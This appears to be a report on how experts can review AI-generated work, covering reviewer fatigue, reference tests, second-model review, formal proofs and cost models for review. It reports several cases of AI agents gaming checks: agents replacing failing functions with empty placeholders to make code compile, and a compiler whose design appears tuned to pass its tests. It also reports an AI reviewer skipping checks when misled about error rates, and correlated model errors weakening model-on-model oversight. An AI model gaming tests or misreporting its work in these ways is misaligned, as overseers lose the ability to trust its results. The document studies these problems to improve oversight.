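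Reviewers judge a model's answer more reliably when they can compare it with a reference answer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study in which heart surgeons rated models' plans for complex cases, then saw answers written by experts and could change their ratings. The surgeons withdrew approval in 7.6% of ratings and newly granted it in 2.6%, which suggests that they had been accepting plausible but wrong reasoning.

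In the experiment with reasoning puzzles, ordinary users who were rewarded for accuracy and learned immediately whether each answer was right were far more likely to override wrong advice, though they still followed some of it (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Reviewers of technical work seldom get such quick feedback. An engineer may not find out for years that a culvert is too small. A firm could give her faster feedback by slipping calculations with known errors into her queue and telling her which ones she missed.

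Rajpurkar proposes that the AI handle the cases it is confident about and doctors handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. In his team's study, the AI's advice helped most when the doctor was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice did harm. The proposal depends on the AI being more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, which is not reliably true of language models on open-ended tasks.

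### More output than people can check

Reviewers can also fail by running out of time. Suppose agents produce ten calculation notes a day, each note takes an hour to check properly, and the engineer reviewing them has four hours a day. She will leave six notes unchecked each day, or 30 by the end of a five-day week. She can keep up by spending 24 minutes on each note, but she will probably miss more errors.

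The medical trials give little reason to expect AI to make experts faster at difficult judgements. Access to GPT-5 did not significantly change how long the nephrology cases took. In another trial, summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. AI can still reduce experts' work on narrow tasks. In a large Swedish mammography trial, AI support cut the reading workload by 44%.

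Flaws found by AI can create a backlog for the people who maintain software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine described a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and test that it breaks nothing else. The count doesn't show how many reports are still unread, because maintainers may have read some and judged them minor or mistaken.

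Programmers complain of a similar imbalance in everyday code review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory from what practitioners have written about it, and one of the posts it lists has "the Human Bottleneck" in its title. Such posts show that reviewers feel the pressure, but they don't measure how long reviews take or how many changes are merged unread.

People with too little time leave parts of the work unexamined. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature family journals. Several noted that AI reviewers had found problems by reading the papers' code. One wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the code, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. Another wrote that an AI's criticism seemed correct but could not be certain, because they had not read all the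 code either.

Sánchez notes that vigilance also declines with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads. People are most tempted to use AI when they are exhausted or working to an artificially tight deadline, but according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, law professors who studied AI-assisted writing advise lawyers not to use it then.

Even a rested reviewer can't detect some failures, because she sees one case at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before any outsider had tested it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Each doctor saw only a few alerts and could not work out these rates. A firm that reviews AI work needs someone to count errors across all the reviews,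 or nobody will notice when a new model is worse than the old one at one kind of calculation.

### Training the next reviewers

Delegation could reduce the supply of good reviewers because experts may lose skills they no longer practise and juniors may never acquire them. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced an AI detection system. The share of procedures in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

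The study can't establish whether getting used to prompts makes doctors search less carefully without them, because patients were not randomly assigned and the season or the mix of patients may have changed. Three months is also too short to tell a lasting loss of skill from a temporary habit.

An experiment with about 100 law students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, gives contrary evidence. The students first wrote a memo that combined several legal sources into a rule, and those who used Gemini 2.5 Pro worked faster and wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better. All the students then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, and those who had used it earlier still did better. The researchers suggest that AI had given them a stronger foundation.

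A less encouraging explanation is that some or all of the AI users' advantage could have come from their much better notes. According to Midwest Frontier AI, whose writer had commented on a draft of the study, the students could consult their own first memo while they worked on the client's problem. A closed-book test of six multiple-choice questions is a cleaner measure of what they had learned, and early AI use did no harm on that test, though it was short and came soon after the work.

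Students then had 20 minutes to revise their client memos with AI. Many weak memos improved, but some of the strongest got worse. Beginners who can't yet tell good suggestions from bad ones may therefore make their own good work worse.

Other evidence is less favourable to early use. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people given fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood but learned the least. One of the Arizona astronomy students worried that younger researchers might accept each next step the model suggests without thinking. Kretz and Steinhagen propose having juniors start a project without the assistant, which would guard against that, but in the Minnesota experiment AI helped most at the start and caused harm at the end. Neither the experiment nor the astronomy course followed anyone for the years it takes to become a competent reviewer.

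## Tests, second models and formal proofs as substitutes for expert reading

If experts can't read everything that models produce, they need other evidence that the work is right. They can test it against known results, have a second model review it, or use a program to check proofs. These methods reduce the amount of reading, but an expert still has to choose the tests, judge the second model's comments, or confirm that a proof proves the intended claim.

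### Working until the tests pass

In a reference test, software runs the agent's work on chosen inputs and compares the output with results already known to be correct. The agent looks at which tests failed and tries again until all of them pass, so nobody has to read the attempts in between.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini used this method in early 2026 to have Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Sixteen agents worked in parallel for two weeks without active supervision, at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler has 100,000 lines, can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and passes 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

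Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' working environment. He found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem. When he saw the agents making a new kind of mistake, he designed a test for it.

Linux needed a different kind of test because it either works as a whole or doesn't, so all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. His test compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result worked, the fault was not in the files compiled with Claude's compiler. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the location. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

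*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger job that already had tests. Bun is software that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. In May 2026, up to 64 agents at a time, running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, translated the code in 11 days. The computing cost about $165,000 at list price. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

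Sumner began by spending three hours with Claude on a guide to translating common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Bun's tests are written in a different language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. They make more than a million comparisons on each operating system. Before accepting the port, he checked that the tests were running and not being skipped.

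That check is worth copying, because an agent can also meet a target without doing the work. When Sumner asked his agents to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Carlini's agents could not make one part of the Linux start-up code small enough, so their compiler calls GCC for that part.

### What a passed test leaves open

The port passed every test and still introduced 19 known errors, all of which Sumner's team has since fixed. One made Bun crash when it read a certain kind of text file with an odd number of bytes, where the old version had ignored the last byte. The tests evidently included no such file. The team now also uses fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of unusual inputs. By July the team had run Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files) 100 billion times this way, which led to about 15 proposed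 fixes.

The C compiler has the same weakness. Lattner (2026), who had built a widely used compiler himself, examined its source code in *The Claude C Compiler*. Several design choices seemed to him designed to pass tests, where a human would have built something more general. He concluded that the compiler would not handle programs outside its test suite well, and its reported bugs appeared to confirm this. The tests were also a poor guide to the speed of the compiled code. With every optimisation on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation off.

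A test also checks answers without checking the reasons for them, which Nguyen describes as verifying "what, not why". The factor of 0.27 in his cosmology program passed every test. The same could easily happen with a drainage channel. Manning's formula, the standard one for calculating the flow, uses the hydraulic radius (the cross-section of the water divided by the length of channel wall it touches) to the power 2/3. If an agent uses the square root instead, it can still match one measured flow exactly by adjusting the roughness of the channel. But when the hydraulic radius is twice as large, the calculated flow will be 11% too low.

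The remedy is to test at points spread across the conditions in which people will use the result. There should be more test points than numbers the agent can adjust, since an agent can often match two measurements by adjusting two numbers. Hiding some points from the agent also helps, because it can tune its work only to the points it sees.

Another test is to set each tuned value to a limit where the answer is known. If the agent has added a factor for debris in a culvert, the engineer can set the debris to zero and check the result against the standard one for a clean pipe. If the two differ, the factor was hiding an error elsewhere. This kind of test helped expose Nguyen's factor after varied test points had missed it. He recommends running it automatically before an agent can save a change, and asking the agent each time whether every tuned number corresponds to a quantity in the theory.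 A program can run the comparison, but someone has to know the correct answer at the limit.

Nguyen thinks compilers avoid this problem because only their output matters, so tests can fully capture correctness. Lattner's findings suggest this holds only in principle, since nobody can test every program people might write. Still, compilers and ports have a big advantage over physics. Developers can easily run GCC or the old version of Bun to get the expected behaviour for almost any new input, whereas a physicist may have only a few measurements to compare with.

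### A second model as reviewer

Sumner also had at least two other instances of Claude review each change, with instructions to assume that it was wrong and find out why. They saw the change but none of the author's reasoning. Sumner's explanation is that authors, human or AI, tend to favour getting their own code accepted.

In one case, the author's code handed a block of memory to another library to release later, but also released it immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

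Most of the 19 errors that got past both the reviewers and the tests came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. One involved an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. In the old Zig code, any instruction inside the assertion always ran. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that is left out of the builds users get, and this one contained an instruction that the development server needed, so the feature worked in debugging builds but broke in released ones. Reviewing the code in a separate session removes the author's bias but doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks, so author and reviewer may both think the two lines are equivalent.

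Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only 33% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

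A likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text, so a question that misleads one model tends to mislead the others. Schwartz used three models from different companies, and all three missed terms in the same places. Both studies are from 2025 and rely largely on questions with fixed answers, so they don't give a rate for late-2026 agents on long tasks.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each get 10% of a set of four-option questions wrong. In one scenario, their errors are independent. In the other, the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

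| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 81% | 85% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 0.3% | 3% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |

In the second scenario, agreement still reduces the risk from 10% to 3.4%, but someone who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of about eight. The figure of one half is invented, so a supervisor would have to measure the real overlap on her own kind of task.

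A second model's objections are more useful than its approval. An engineer can check a specific objection, such as "this pipe is too small in section 3", by looking at section 3. If the model raises no objection, she has only its past record on similar work to tell her how much that means. She can make an objection easier to check by asking for a test that fails because of the alleged error.

Giving the second model a different task may also reveal errors that another reading would miss. According to a one-line summary on the link site Backlist, leading models overlooked bugs in a blockchain program during ordinary review, then found them when asked to prove properties of the code.

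### Proofs that software checks

People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq. They state the claim in a formal language, then write the proof as a series of steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. A proof with a mistake fails this check, so nobody needs to trust the author or read the proof to know that it is valid.

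A proof's length matters much less when a computer checks it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days, working largely by itself, to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof had 129 pages, and experts needed months to verify it.

Programs are also mathematical objects, so people can prove things about them, though this used to take years of expert work. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. They started from existing fuzzing tests, which run a program on many inputs and check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при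 помощи AI* (2026), they converted these tests automatically into formal statements. Each statement is that no input up to a set size can cause a crash.

No amount of testing could establish that, because there are about 10^241 different inputs of just 100 bytes. The proofs cover inputs of up to 64 megabytes and are about 180 million lines long. During the work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

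EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply to 239 particular ways of calling the libraries, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux. They show that the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, which is less than showing that the libraries are secure. The program can still return the wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. These rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

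Errors can also lie outside the part that was proved. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test in which Claude helped to run a verified program 105 million times. The test found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run. Some projects reduce this risk by proving properties of the compiled program instead of its source code. The result then doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs, as Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

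### Confirming that the statement is the right one

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people wanted to prove, because the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. For example, a formal statement about a program that sorts a list might require only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that requirement. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

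Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 formalised some of Anthropic's software and produced 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. Their company, Runtime Verification, works on such problems, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

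The developers of a blockchain system proved that any transaction the system accepts can pay at least its processing fees. According to category.xyz, the proof took people four working weeks in July 2025, and the developers would now expect agents to do more than 95% of the work. Someone who understands what could go wrong in a payment system must still choose which property to prove.

Formal proofs can greatly reduce how much people have to read. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the reference software for the Signal messaging protocol. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The specifications and the model of the processor, which people have to trust, total about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the length of the proofs. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and the agents that wrote the proofs could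 succeed only by proving the approved versions.

OpenAI's November 2026 result on matrix multiplication shows what this reading involves. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ operations, and mathematicians had sought the lowest possible exponent for over 50 years. Many expected it to be 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, in a 111-page paper and a formal version in Lean.

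Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, read the short formal statement. It defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. It then defines the exponent from the slowest achievable growth in the number of these operations. The claim is that this exponent equals 9/4. A reader who knows the field can compare these definitions with the usual ones without following the proof.

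Maier found one difference: the paper's theorem allows programs to divide, but the formal statement does not. This hardly matters for the exponent, because the mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change it over infinite number systems. But the paper also proves that multiplying two n-by-n tables takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, and the formal proof does not cover that bound. Judging where this difference matters takes expertise in the subject.

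Software can help with part of this job. The tool Comparator confirms that a Lean proof establishes exactly the given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody can add an extra assumption unnoticed. On 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reported rebuilding the formal proof independently and passing it through two checking programs.

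In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers from the same collection after a sign error was found. None of the three had been formalised. Experts still read correct results, because a valid proof may not make clear why the result is true. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the faster method that OpenAI had published in October. Other mathematicians showed that this kind of method could never achieve an exponent below 9/4.

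### What makes a field checkable

Tests, second models and formal proofs work best when someone can define exactly what counts as correct, when correct answers are available from a source other than the model, and when checking takes far less effort than the work itself. They also work better when software can check the thing people will use, such as a proof, rather than a representation of it, such as a drawing of a bridge.

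| Field | Exact standard of correctness | Independent source of right answers | Gap between what software checks and what people use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes, after formalisation | Proof kernel | None, if the statement is right |
| Software | For ports, published standards and absence of crashes, but rarely for new products | Old version, established program or proof | Small, mainly hardware and surrounding software |
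| Physics | For calculations, but not for the choice of theory | Older programs, limiting cases and measurements | The equations may leave out an effect that matters |
| Engineering design | For the limits in design codes | Code-checking software, standard calculations and physical tests | The site and materials may differ from the design |
| Clinical work | For a few items, such as maximum doses | Later tests and outcomes, which may never come | The record may be incomplete or wrong |

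Mathematics is the easiest of these fields to check, followed closely by much of software. In both, experts can skip most of the lines of proof or code and concentrate on theorem statements, specifications and tests. Software is harder to check when the goal is a new product. Lattner observes that no test suite exists for an idea that doesn't exist yet, and that good design is hard to quantify. The maintainers who rejected code that had passed its tests often objected to design faults of this kind.

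How well tests can replace expert reading varies more in physics. A new version of an established calculation has almost as many reference answers as a software port. Nguyen also notes that some problems, such as predicting the shape of a protein, only require the right numbers, so comparing the results with measurements is enough. When physicists want an explanation, someone has to examine the mechanism, because a wrong one can produce the right numbers.

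In engineering design, software can do parts of the review. With an external verifier, as described earlier, nearly all of the agents' structures complied with the design code, but the verifier could check only the limits in that code. For the culvert, the engineer can use software to compare the flow calculation with an established program's results at many rainfall levels. She still has to check that the agent used the right rainfall station and accounted for the larger pipe upstream, because the calculation will pass these tests even if its inputs are wrong.

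Clinical work offers the fewest such checks. Software can compare a prescription with dose limits and known interactions, but a diagnosis usually has no reference answer at the time of the decision. A patient's recovery doesn't prove the diagnosis was right, since many illnesses get better without treatment. A second model reads the same record as the first, so their agreement won't reveal a symptom the record omits, whereas a doctor can go back and ask the patient.

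## How much review a task needs as complexity and stakes rise

When software can't determine whether a result is right, someone has to read it. To decide how long to spend, an engineer can first ask whether delegating the task still saves time once she has reviewed the result. She can then decide how much more checking to do based on the harm a mistake could cause.

### Whether delegating saves time

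Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time experts would save on GDPval's office tasks by trying a model first. The expert has the model do the task, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough. On average this takes

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

If an expert reviews the model's work and does the task herself when that work is unacceptable, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time she would need on her own, and w is the chance that the model's work is acceptable. For a seven-hour task that needs an hour of review, with negligible model time and a w of 47.6% (the score of Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025), the expected time is 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours, which saves the expert a third of her time.

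If the model's own time is negligible, delegating saves time whenever R is less than w × H. This means that review time, as a fraction of the time a person would need to do the job, must be smaller than the chance that the work is acceptable. In this example, a one-hour review is 14% of a seven-hour job, so even a model that succeeds one time in six would save a little time. In GDPval, graders needed 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable that took an expert 404 minutes to produce, so the break-even success rate is 27%.

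| Model | Wins against the expert | Speed-up, one attempt | Speed-up, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o is below the break-even point, so using it takes the expert more time than it saves, and trying again adds to the loss. If the chance of success stays the same, each new attempt adds R and saves w × H on average, so retrying increases the expected gain or loss. In practice, the chance tends to be lower after a failure, because a model fails some tasks every time. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert can improve her request after a failure and will review faster as she gets to know the task.

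The win rate is only a rough substitute for w. The 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 includes ties, while the table counts only outright wins. Both measures can understate how much of the work is usable, since a deliverable can lose to an expert's and still be good enough. The formula also assumes that the expert redoes every failed task from scratch, but she may only need to correct a few figures. Lijo (2026) calculated in *Counting the Bandages* that GPT-5's speed-up with one attempt could be from 1.12, if every failure means a full redo, to 3.56, if corrections take no time. Even a perfect model that worked instantly could not achieve a speed-up above 3.7 while the expert spends 109 minutes on review. When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's time.

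As models improve, review therefore takes up a growing share of the remaining time. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, concludes that AI is worthwhile even with full review when checking takes much less effort than producing, as in extracting fields from documents, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. An engineer can compare a list of pipe diameters with the drawings in minutes, but to check an agent's choice of where a road should cross a stream, she has to weigh the alternatives herself.

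GDPval's win rates decline steadily from their peak on tasks under two hours, but a success on a longer task saves more time. If a two-hour task has a 50% chance of success, the expert can spend up to one hour on review before losing time on average, and if a 40-hour task has a 25% chance, she can spend up to ten. Whether ten hours is enough depends on how hard the errors are to find.

AI can also make tasks wait longer even when it reduces the average time people spend on each one. In *Queue & AI* (2026), Bartolucci and Vivo model a team whose tasks wait in line for human attention. In one of their examples, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few errors escape review and later need long repairs, which delay the tasks behind them. Tasks then spend longer in the queue than they would without AI, unless the team was already busy more than about 76% of the time.

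GDPval's calculation also leaves out the cost of serious errors that review misses. Trying GPT-5 once lowered the average cost of a task from $361 to about $306. Experts rated 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, which is at most 1.8% of all its deliverables. If review missed all of those, damage averaging about $3,000 each would cancel the saving.

Lijo calculated a similar break-even figure for an experiment in which business consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% got the right answer. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if finding and undoing a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes.

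### How much review the stakes justify

A simple model shows how the right amount of review depends on the stakes. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. Let p be the chance that the work contains a serious error, L the loss if that error takes effect, c the reviewer's hourly cost and r the hours she spends. If there is an error, the chance that she still hasn't found it after r hours is e^(−kr), where k is her detection rate. At k = 1 she has a 63% chance of finding it in the first hour, and the same chance in each later hour if she hasn't found it yet. At k = 0.25 the chance is 22% an hour. The total expected cost is

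expected cost = c × r + p × L × e^(−kr)

She should stop when another minute of review would cost as much as the loss it is expected to prevent. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = (1/k) × ln(kpL/c)

If kpL is less than c, the logarithm is negative and even the first minute costs more than it saves, so the best r is zero. With a reviewer who costs $100 an hour and a 20% chance of error, the results are:

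| Loss from an error | Review time, k = 1 | Review time, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.7 hours | None |
| $10,000 | 3.0 hours | 6.4 hours |
| $100,000 | 5.3 hours | 15.6 hours |
| $1,000,000 | 7.6 hours | 24.9 hours |

Review time grows more slowly than the stakes. When errors are easy to find, a loss 1,000 times as large calls for only 11 times as much review, because each hour of review removes most of the remaining risk. Review time depends more on how hard the errors are to find. For a million-dollar loss, cutting the detection rate by three-quarters more than triples the review time. Complexity can therefore add more hours than higher stakes do, if it makes errors harder to find.

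Lijo uses search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects, to derive essentially the same rule that Bartolucci and Vivo derive from their model of a queue. Their agreement shows that the rule follows from common assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe real reviewers.

The formula also helps with choosing a reviewer. The minimum expected cost depends on the reviewer's hourly rate c and detection rate k only through the ratio c/k, so someone who finds errors four times as fast is worth four times the hourly rate. For the million-dollar job, a specialist at $400 an hour with k = 1 produces the same expected cost as a generalist at $100 an hour with k = 0.25, but the specialist finishes in 6.2 hours instead of 24.9.

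If a better agent cuts the chance of error from 20% to 2%, the million-dollar job still needs 5.3 hours of review at k = 1. The chance that an error remains after review is c/(kL), or 0.01%, with either agent. As Lijo points out, a reviewer who follows this rule gets the work done faster with a better agent, but the finished work is no more accurate until the agent is good enough to go unchecked.

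That point comes when p falls below c/(kL). With k = 1, the threshold is 10% for a loss of $1,000 and 0.01% for a loss of $1 million. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the threshold, a reviewer must check about three divided by the threshold jobs of the same kind and find no errors. That is about 30 jobs at 10% and about 30,000 at 0.01%. A firm can therefore check enough jobs to justify skipping review when an error would cause a small loss, but rarely when it would cause a very large one. Laws and professional rules may require review in any case.

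Until she has such a record, the engineer has to guess p, and it is safer to guess too high. If she thinks the agent on the million-dollar job is ten times as reliable as it is, she saves $230 of review at k = 1 but adds $900 to the expected loss, a net cost of $670. If she thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is, she spends an extra $230 on review and reduces the expected loss by $90, a net cost of $140.

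Lijo tested how too much trust affects AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the instructions stated the true error rate, no wrong figures remained in the finished briefs. When the instructions stated a rate of 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help. Lijo had written the costs of checking and of errors into the instructions, so the test shows little about how people behave.

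### Where the assumptions fail

More hours don't help when the reviewer can't recognise the error. Someone who didn't know the theory could have studied the factor of 0.27 in Nguyen's cosmology program for a week without seeing anything wrong. If k is close enough to zero, the formula gives a review time of zero, because this person's review would waste her time without reducing the expected loss. The work still isn't safe to use, so she should find a reviewer who knows the field, devise a test that exposes the error, or not delegate the task.

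A reviewer can often recognise only some of the errors. Bartolucci and Vivo include this in their model as a minimum error rate that no amount of review can remove. Suppose that 2 percentage points of the 20% come from errors the reviewer would never recognise. On the million-dollar job, the formula still gives about 7.5 hours of review for the other errors, which reduces the expected loss from them to $100. The unrecognisable errors add another $20,000, and the number of hours spent on review gives no indication of that risk.

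The hardest errors that the reviewer can recognise determine the review time. If half of the errors have a detection rate of 1 and half have a rate of 0.25, the million-dollar job needs about 22 hours of review, not much less than if all the errors were hard. Reviewers tend to find the easy errors early, so someone who finds several in the first hour and none in the next two may conclude too soon that the work is clean.

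The formula also assumes that each hour gives her a fresh chance of finding the error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) similarly treats detection in successive rounds of checking as independent. But someone who accepted a wrong assumption on the first reading will probably accept it on the second. A second check is more likely to find the error if it uses a different method or is done by a colleague who hasn't seen the first reviewer's notes. When Lijo replaced the detection curve with other curves, review time no longer grew with the logarithm of the error rate, so the hours in the table are only a rough guide.

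Errors in different jobs may not be independent either. If an agent sizes 100 culverts and a mistake in any one would cost $1,000, the formula gives about 0.7 hours of review per culvert, or 69 hours in all. But if all 100 calculations use one spreadsheet, a wrong equation in it would cost $100,000, and the engineer should first spend about five hours checking the spreadsheet. She can then check each culvert's own inputs much more quickly.

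A single figure for average loss hides rare disasters. If 99 errors in 100 cost $1,000 each and the other costs $10 million, the average is about $101,000, for which the formula gives 5.3 hours at k = 1. An insurer with thousands of such jobs could accept that average, but one $10 million error would bankrupt a small firm, and averaging can't make up for a death. For such cases, safety engineers limit the probability of the worst outcome. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

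With a limit of this kind, the required review is (1/k) × ln(p/limit) hours, whatever the reviewer costs. To reduce a 20% chance of error to one in 100,000, a reviewer would need 9.9 hours at k = 1 and about 40 hours at k = 0.25. Nobody has shown that people keep finding errors at a steady rate for that long. When the stakes are very high, an independent calculation or a physical test is a better use of the money than a second week of reading.

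Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as they get used to an agent. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in 2025. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over roughly the same period. The agents improved during those months, so some of the extra approval was probably deserved, and the study did not measure how many errors got through. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that they were reading less closely.

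A long queue has a similar effect, because an hour spent on one job delays all the others and so costs more than the reviewer's wage. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who takes this into account will let more work through unread when she is busy. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the reviewer raises her threshold for checking a draft from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The same happens in a firm whose hardest jobs all arrive just before a deadline, unless it sets aside time for high-stakes reviews.

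### Milestones, stalled work and irreversible steps

These calculations assume that all review happens at the end, but an engineer can often use the same hours better by reviewing during the work. Before the agent calculates anything, she can confirm in a few minutes that its plan uses the right rainfall station, the authority's design standard and the diameter of the new pipe upstream. A mistake in any of these would be harder to spot in a finished note.

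People seem to examine plans more carefully than individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Most of those actions are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers review such requests, one of which it had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic alternative. The decline still suggests that asking for approval at every step uses up attention that reviewers need for the few steps that matter.

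Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A language model classified the decisions, and the study had no data on whether anyone later used the work.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without their approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching for trouble, though the figures don't show whether they caught more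 errors.

On the simplest tasks that customers gave to agents built on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions, compared with 67% on the most complex tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rule that harder work needs more review, because approving single actions is different from reviewing the result. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. Anthropic also can't see reviews that happen after the agent has finished.

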